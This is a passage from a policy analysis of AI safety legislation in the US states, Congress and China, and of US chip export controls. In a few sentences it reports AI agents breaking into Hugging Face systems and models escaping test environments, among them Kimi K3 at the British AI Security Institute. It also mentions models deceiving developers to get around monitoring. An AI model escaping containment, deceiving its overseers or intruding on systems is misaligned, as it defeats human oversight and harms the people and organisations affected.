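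Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule based on one can override a state law, so the order put pressure on states indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. One ground for listing a law was that it forced developers to disclose information in violation of their free speech rights, an argument that could be used against California's SB 53.

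The order's stated reason was that American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win the AI race. In a later news release that Maui Now quoted, the White House warned that a patchwork of state laws would undermine "our ability to lead in the global AI race". Democrats in Congress responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to block the order. One supporter argued that Congress should get the technology right, but that states "must not be penalized for acting in the public interest" in the meantime.

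### What the three state laws require

The three surviving laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute. None requires developers to get state permission before releasing a model.

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It puts most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

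- publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
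- leave staff free to report serious dangers without retaliation.

SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. It also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller companies, although the cluster depends on future funding. The law therefore combines California's safety rules with a small step towards public AI infrastructure.

SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its audit requirement. A summer 2025 draft required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

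New York narrowed its law at a later stage, after the legislature had passed it. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's law. Companies still have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

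A political fund backed by technology investors attacked the RAISE Act as one of the state laws that would "open the door for China" in the AI race, and campaigned against its author, Assemblymember Alex Bores. This may have added to the pressure on Hochul. But she defended the final text as a common standard with California, and companies would want consistent rules even if China had no AI industry. Companies' objections to cost, liability and differing rules seem to be the main reason the state laws were narrowed.

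Illinois then restored one of the lost duties. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois was the third state to legislate, and it went further than the first two despite Trump's threat of lawsuits.

### The Great American AI Act

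On June 4, 2026, representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Illinois legislature had just acted on its bill, and IAPP's *A view from DC* judged that the timing was probably not a coincidence.

The draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks that include how they manage risks from models used inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times'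 *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

For the largest developers, the draft was therefore stricter than SB 53 in some respects. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its definition of a critical safety incident was broader in one way because it didn't require actual harm, so companies would have had to report some near misses. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which the state laws include.

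Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the freeze could override all three. Either way, state legislators could no longer strengthen their own rules when a new danger appeared.

Brad Carson, president of the safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that it did too little to justify blocking state laws.

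Obernolte said the draft would help ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said it would let the country set the global standard. Neither claimed that any particular state requirement would help China get ahead. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. Some companies also opposed it, and many observers thought it unlikely to get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

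The sponsors then gave up much of the freeze. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which limited preemption to three functions instead of all rules on development, according to the LessWrong analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*. Every developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and have an annual independent audit. The bill also included an emergency power for the government.

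Audits had gone from twice a year in the June draft to once a year. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also limited catastrophic risk to harm from a "single incident", as the state laws do but the June draft did not. Obernolte still spoke of keeping the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but the sponsors presented the bill mainly as a way to get clear, uniform rules and spare smaller companies unnecessary paperwork.

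### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a single federal rule holds regardless of competition with China. A developer normally releases the same model across the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set policy for people who can't vote for its legislators. The federal government also has classified intelligence and testing staff that a state attorney general lacks. A single reporting office would be more likely to notice that several companies had suffered the same kind of incident.

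Differences between state laws can waste effort too. A company might have to report the same incident to several offices, in different formats and under slightly different definitions. This matters most to smaller developers, since legal work costs them a larger share of their revenue.

For now, the three frontier laws are similar enough that this burden looks modest. A company that reports within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's usual 15-day deadline, and it can publish one framework that covers both laws. The heaviest duties also fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The case for preemption would be much stronger if one state required what another forbade. It would also be much stronger if Congress passed a federal law at least as strict as the state laws, but it hasn't. Without such a law, a freeze would reduce developers' duties without making them more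 consistent.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

The summer's security incidents, especially the Hugging Face breach, made many legislators want stronger rules. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had backed the June draft, pushed to add requirements for containing models to the bill. The legislators who wrote the three state laws went further and asked leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). Such an agreement would reduce the fear that a cautious company will lose to a faster one, but only among companies that join, and Chinese developers might not.

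Senate negotiators were still trying to combine tougher rules with preemption. Their September draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory federal standards as "a strong floor", with states free to add to them. They warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

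By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which overrides stronger state laws. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes from representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

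| Proposal | Who tests models | Who can block a release | What binds developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, if a model is dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, by refusing approval | A licence for each advanced model before release |
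| SAFE | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary | Government-set safety standards and liability for harm to third parties |

The independent verification organisations in FRONTIER and MONITOR are outside bodies that would check developers' models. Senator Schiff had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), arguing that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

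SAFE is the strictest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which matters because a model can break into other systems even if it is never released. CAISI could also require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The race argument is much stronger against this power than against a duty to publish a safety plan, because limiting capability growth would slow American developers on purpose. Whether slowing them is worth the risk depends on how dangerous rapid progress is and whether China would slow down too.

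When SAFE's sponsors announced their outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy welcomed the room it leaves for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors didn't discuss China in the announcement.

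SAFE's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment, which means July 2028 if SAFE became law in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues call 18 months a very long wait at the current pace of AI progress. They don't give start dates for FRONTIER or MONITOR. The state laws have a clear advantage in timing, since California's already applies.

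Some companies want a weaker federal law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and attributed it to the company's business interests. If Hashim is right, even a company that supported state safety laws may resist rules that could stop a release.

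### After the November election

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 election and take over in January. Their House leaders, who had opposed the Great American AI Act, will choose committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote. A broad freeze on state laws is therefore much less likely to pass than it was in June. The election reinforced a shift against preemption that had begun in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act.

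It didn't settle whether Congress will pass safety rules. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump, who has called for a single federal standard, could veto a bill that leaves the state laws in place. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Maloy's support for SAFE is useful, but SAFE would need many more Republican votes.

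Some Republicans may be open to persuasion. Representative Nathaniel Moran has argued in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. A poll for the same publication found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

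## China: rules for generative AI alongside a national push to build it

China had binding rules for chatbots about two years before California passed its law on frontier models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The final version, issued three months later, required much less of developers and included promises of public support for them. Few governments have softened an AI rule so visibly between the draft and the final version. But both versions dealt mainly with what chatbots may say to the public, and it's unclear how much of the change was due to foreign competition.

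### The draft and the final rules of 2023

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated the April text. The July text is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The main differences are:

| Subject | April draft | July final version |
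|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Only services to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Developers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective measures to make it more so |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Developers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
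| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, but officials can suspend the service |
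| Promotion of AI | One short article | Several articles, covering chips, shared computing power and public data |

The most important change for frontier models is in scope. The final rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without a security assessment under these rules. The Chinese wording of the draft can also be read as covering only work intended for a service offered to the public, so the July version may have clarified the scope as much as narrowed it.

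The April draft's requirements for training data were nearly impossible to meet, since no developer can guarantee that trillions of tokens are true. The final version requires developers to try to make their data accurate, but not to guarantee it. It also adds a requirement that they use lawfully obtained base models as well as lawful data, which matters because many Chinese companies adapt models trained by others.

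The final rules add extensive language on development. They commit the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security" and to supervising the technology in a "tolerant and cautious" way. They encourage independent innovation in algorithms, chips and software, as well as Chinese participation in writing international rules. They also call for public training data and shared computing resources.

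Some controls survived or grew. The content rules still start by requiring socialist values and banning content that incites the overthrow of the state. A new article requires the CAC to have other agencies block foreign services that break Chinese rules. Strict content control has also shielded Chinese developers from a strong competitor, ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in mainland China.

TAG Alliances, a network of law firms, described the final requirements as friendlier to business and innovation than the draft. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) had set out practical difficulties with the draft and suggested changes. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng used public statements by companies and legal experts during the comment period to gauge what they wanted.

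The list of signatories suggests another reason for the change. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final version, according to Cooley's *China Issues Measures On Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They included the state planning agency and the ministries for science and for industry, which are all responsible for helping Chinese technology companies grow. The text doesn't mention the United States or any other rival. The encouragement of Chinese-made chips shows concern about dependence on foreign technology, but there is no official statement that the data or scope rules changed for that reason. The evidence for the race argument is therefore weaker here than for the American 90-day review.

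### How a chatbot gets approval

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public goes through roughly the following steps:

1. It checks its training data and the model's answers against a technical standard, or pays an outside body to do so.
2. It files the service with the provincial office of the CAC and the algorithm with the national office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing".
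3. Officials review the documents and can put their own questions to the model.
4. Once the service passes, the CAC adds it to a public list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

A business that builds an app on a model already on the list only has to register with its local office.

The standard, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, sets pass marks for its tests. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing by making the chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The standard mentions malicious software, biological weapons and models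 that copy themselves only as long-term risks that developers should keep in mind, so a company can pass without measuring any of them.

Approvals were slow at first. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public only at the end of August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. Cui (2025) reports that 64 services had completed the process by December 2023 and 302 a year later. By the end of 2025 the total was 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It reached 796 in February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports another 72 in March and April. That brought the total to 868 services, plus about 530 registered apps.

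Few of these are frontier models. Of the 201 models on the capital's list, 92 were developed independently and 109 were adapted from models that had already passed, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*. A small company's customer service bot can go through the same process as a model from DeepSeek, because the process depends on whether the public can access a service, not on how capable the model is.

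### Public money and the AI Plus plan

China has many competing AI developers, supported by its central and local governments, rather than a single national language model. President Xi Jinping set out the economic reasoning in October 2018, when he compared AI to the "lead goose" that makes flying easier for the rest of the flock. China Daily's *China steps up AI growth, governance* (2026) puts the value of the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) in 2025, with over 6,200 companies.

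Cities pay part of the companies' costs. In July 2025, for example, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers that businesses can use to rent computing power. Local governments also buy shares in the companies. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, raised more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou. By the definition used for Switzerland's or Singapore's projects, Zhipu's GLM models are partly national models, although the company is commercial and has private shareholders.

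National funds are larger. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) links to its reports that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) had begun investing by October 2026, and that the state had finished distributing 800 billion yuan of policy financing that favoured AI and the digital economy, among other fields. *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reported that the planning agency had quoted an estimate of 4 trillion yuan (roughly $600 billion) in new direct investment in the country's computing network from 2026 to 2030. This is a forecast, not a government budget. The agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said that computing capacity for AI at the end of June was 2.8 times that of a year earlier, and warned local authorities not to rush into building more all at once.

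The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan's main targets are for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 in fields from factories and shops to public services. The plan sets no date for having the world's most capable model.

The current five-year plan (2026–2030) continues this approach. In November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said that China had built more than 10,000 advanced smart factories that use AI for tasks such as checking products for defects. The government will build test centres for AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). In the same article Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council institute, says that the main obstacles to using AI in manufacturing are data,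 reliability and cost, not the limits of large models. If Yang is right, Chinese factories would benefit more from a cheap, reliable model than from a better frontier model.

### DeepSeek and open-weight models

DeepSeek released R1, its low-cost rival to the best American models, on January 20, 2025. The company belonged to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had also founded a hedge fund. It had not been one of the government's favourites, but Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release, and in February he attended a widely publicised meeting to which Xi had invited business leaders. In April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, held a study session on AI, their first since 2018 according to AI Safety in China. At the session, Xi called for self-reliance in AI and for AI that is safe and controllable.

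DeepSeek's success strengthened the case for private developers and for using computing power efficiently, which mattered because US export controls restrict China's access to the best chips. Local governments soon began using DeepSeek's models in their own offices. The policy of spreading AI through the economy predates this success, since the government first used the phrase "AI Plus" in March 2024. DeepSeek also had to follow the existing rules. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists it among the services that had completed the filing process by the end of March 2025.

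The success of R1, an open-weight model, encouraged other Chinese developers to release open-weight models too. They have good commercial reasons to do so. A foreign company that distrusts Chinese servers can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so the developer gains users without using scarce chips to serve them. Other developers also find faults and improve the model for free. The government benefits too, because a model the whole world can use spreads Chinese technology. Wang said in November that China would promote open-source AI as a public good for everyone.

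Developers also cite security as a reason to release open models, since defenders can inspect and modify them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, because more restricted American models had proved less useful. But attackers can also modify open models to remove their safeguards. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, which suggests that Chinese open-weight models now pose some of the same risks as the closed American ones.

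The 2023 rules cover open-weight models poorly. They place duties on whoever provides a service to the public, so a company that publishes a model's parameters abroad and runs no chatbot in China may have very few duties. A Chinese company that downloads the model and offers it as a chatbot must go through the approval process, but no one checks what foreign users could do with the model.

### Severe risks

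The main document on severe risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. It was the first such Chinese document to describe a loss of control explicitly, saying that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for power. The September 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles, according to The Straits Times.

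The revision also added measures for developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts over 30 across the stages of a model's life, such as being able to return to an earlier version during development, checking outside tools for weaknesses before deployment, and keeping logs afterwards. The committee issued a third version in September 2026, and that month the regulator drew attention to loss of control and to AI's possible use in biological attacks, as the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reported. These frameworks are non-binding guidance.

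The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding and has a new clause on AI, but the clause is short and general. It commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't specify what a developer must test or when a model is too dangerous to release. AI Safety in China treated the clause mainly as a sign that officials were still paying attention to AI.

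Officials added more specific rules in 2026, mostly for particular uses of AI:

- In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.
- A binding rule on AI companions banned virtual partners for minors and required parental consent for children under 14. It also relaxed several requirements from the draft, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.
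- In July the authorities began work on a safety benchmark for large models. Its stated concerns include leaked data and made-up answers, as described by Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

None of these is a law on frontier models like California's. They don't set a compute threshold or require a developer to prove before release that its model can't help someone build a weapon. The guidelines on agents come closest to addressing the danger of a model escaping control, but they cover systems in use. The 2023 exemption for research and internal use still applies.

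Rivalry with the United States has made Chinese officials more worried about severe risks, at least in cybersecurity. On September 13, 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. American officials reacted to Mythos in much the same way. Fear of a rival's model gives a government reason to strengthen its defences but little reason to restrain its own developers.

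Eighteen companies reported in 2025 on how they were carrying out a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to the law firm Bird & Bird (2025). On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on four severe risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the company sorts its unreleased models into three levels.

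The levels depend on what competitors have already released (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). A level 1 model is weaker in a given risk area than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety checks. A level 2 model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best closed ones, so it needs further analysis and approval from an internal ethics committee. A level 3 model matches or beats the frontier, and DeepSeek will publish its parameters only if tests show a wide margin of safety. The company tests every planned open-weight release without the filters it uses on its own website, because people who download the model won't have them.

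This policy is sensible in several ways, especially its tests without filters, but it ties DeepSeek's caution to what its competitors release. If another company publishes a more dangerous open-weight model, the ceiling for level 1 rises, and DeepSeek can release an equally risky model with fewer checks than before. One more such model often adds little danger once the first is public, but if several developers follow this reasoning, the accepted level of risk can rise with each release. The policy is also voluntary, and most members of the ethics committee are DeepSeek staff.

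### The general AI law

China still had no general AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin. The State Council had listed a draft for submission to the legislature in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in the 2025 plan with vaguer wording about the "healthy development" of AI. The change came a few months after DeepSeek's release. The government may have become more confident in China's developers and not wanted to burden them, but officials didn't give that reason, and the draft had already missed its planned submission twice.

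The push for a comprehensive AI law regained momentum in 2026. In March the legislature promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, CGTN (2026) reported. The cabinet went further in its agenda for the year, calling for faster work on a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. The planning agency repeated that call in July and again on November 3, when Wang said that China would speed up "foundational" legislation on AI and write safety standards for the whole life of a system. The agency hasn't published a draft or a date.

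By October 2026, groups of legal scholars at several universities, including Nanjing and Zhejiang, had proposed their own versions. One expert draft would protect whistleblowers. These proposals may influence the official text, but none has legal force.

The scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defend the slow pace in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They argue that China should regulate particular uses first, learn from them, and pass a general law when conditions are right. For now, they want legislators to focus on removing barriers to AI development and filling gaps such as who is liable for harm. They also want to turn the existing rules on algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-level law, which would make them easier to enforce. Their approach is reasonable for hiring software or medical devices, where mistakes show up gradually.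 It suits severe risks less well, because a country would have to go through a disaster before it could learn from it.

The planning agency has become the main public voice for the law. It also promotes AI Plus and the computing network, so it has a reason to prefer rules that companies find easy to follow.

### Catching up, control or wide use

Domestic reasons explain each of China's moves to soften or delay AI rules at least as well as a wish to catch up with the United States does. The data requirements were unworkable, companies complained, and economic ministries joined in the drafting. Some observers think that China relaxes its rules to catch up. Their best evidence is the July 2023 text, and the softer rule on AI companions and the delayed general law also fit this view. In Chinese debate, however, the race argument is used mostly against slowing down in general. In September, for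 example, the state newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's call for slower AI development as a "Cold War" tactic.

Others describe China's controls as strict. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Eco-Business) argues that China already has the extensive rules that American executives are asking for, and Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) found much more enforcement on AI in the last two months of 2025. This description is right for public services, where approval takes work and the political tests have no equivalent in the United States. The controls probably did delay Chinese chatbots in 2023. They are unlikely to be slowing developers much now, with hundreds of approvals a year and Kimi K3 close to the American frontier. Access to chips limits Chinese developers more. Strict control of political content is also little evidence of safety, since a model can give perfect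 answers about Chinese history and still help an attacker break into a power station.

The view that Chinese leaders care most about wide use of AI explains more of the evidence, including the targets in AI Plus, the money for factories and test centres, and the government's support for cheap open-weight models. It also explains why officials regulate AI services offered to the public but not research, since people won't use chatbots and agents that they don't trust. But the five-year plan also seeks breakthroughs in core technologies, computing capacity has nearly tripled in a year, and Chinese companies are trying to build the most capable models whether or not the government has set that as a target. A policy designed for wide use places few binding safety rules on those models until they are released to the public.

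## US restrictions on chips and Chinese models, and the Gulf states

The tightest limit on China's AI developers comes from the United States, which since October 2022 has used export controls (legal limits on supplying a technology to other countries) to keep the best AI chips out of China. American policy had previously aimed to stay a generation or two ahead in such technologies. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department introduced the controls to widen the lead by slowing China down. Some supporters also defend them on safety grounds, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful.

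### The first chip controls

On October 7, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Companies now needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, and officials would refuse most applications. The rule also restricted the machines that make such chips, so that China couldn't easily replace the imports. BIS said that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, though the rule came seven weeks before ChatGPT and so wasn't a response to chatbots.

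The first rule applied only to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. So Nvidia sold China the H800, which exchanged data more slowly than the restricted H100 but did the arithmetic for training about as fast. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS stopped testing chips' data-transfer speed and judged them by arithmetic performance alone. It used total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, above the new limit of 4,800 for data-centre chips. BIS also added a test of performance per square millimetre of chip, so that buyers couldn't get around the limit by connecting many small chips. It wanted to cover weaker chips that were "still useful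 for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), observers already expected further updates at least once a year.

The 2023 rule also required licences for chip exports to several countries outside China, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. American officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips there over the internet or building data centres through shell companies (Winter-Levy, 2025, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*).

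### The AI Diffusion rule

A week before Biden left office in January 2025, his administration extended its controls on AI chip exports to most of the world. Eighteen close allies kept almost unrestricted access to American chips, and adversaries such as China stayed blocked. Most other countries could each import about 50,000 H100s or their equivalent through 2027, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Companies in those countries could get more if they accepted strict security conditions. The aim was to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries, and to use chips as a bargaining tool elsewhere.

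For the first time, BIS also controlled the export of models. Developers would have needed a licence to export the parameters of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That much computing cost about $70 million, and no system had yet reached the threshold, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. The rule exempted open-weight models, and the threshold would have risen as those models improved, because restricting a capability that anyone can download achieves little.

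The rule was partly a safety measure. The official reasons for it, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), included the danger that advanced models would help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons and make cyberattacks more powerful. Requiring companies to guard their models against theft also makes it harder for terrorist groups to get copies.

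Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, warning that it would give most of the world's AI market to Chinese companies such as Huawei. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly argued that countries short of American chips might turn to rival technologies led by China. Biden's officials replied that Huawei couldn't yet export many advanced chips because China needed them at home. The officials had the better evidence at the time, but their answer would weaken as Chinese production grew.

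In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with countries in the middle group. The first reason is a general complaint about regulation, but the second is closer to the race argument, because the administration wanted those countries to buy American technology. The main requirements never took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

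The announcement also caused confusion about the rules for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Those companies had needed licences for advanced chips since November 2023, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that this requirement stayed in force throughout. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the announcement created a gap in the restrictions that lasted a year, until BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026. It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies obtained then, and the guidance let data centres keep using those chips.

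### Selling to China again

In April 2025 Trump's officials restricted sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for that market after the 2023 rule, but in July they said they would allow them again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". By this reasoning, a total ban helps China in the long run because it guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers.

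In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for H200 applications with case-by-case review. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic speed, which puts its TPP at more than three times the limit BIS set in 2023.

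The permission came with conditions. According to the Federal Register, sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales of the same product or delay American orders. Buyers also had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that exporters had to confirm that the chips wouldn't go to military or intelligence users. This is hard to verify once a chip is inside a Chinese data centre, which was one reason BIS had originally controlled chip exports to the whole country.

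### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also legally use the best chips by renting them in countries such as Malaysia. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The chip stayed where it was, so no one needed a licence to rent it to a Chinese customer.

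A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrowed this opening. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main requirements:

- Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP.
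- Data centres that are connected and share work count as one.
- Data centres already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, which means by mid-February 2027.
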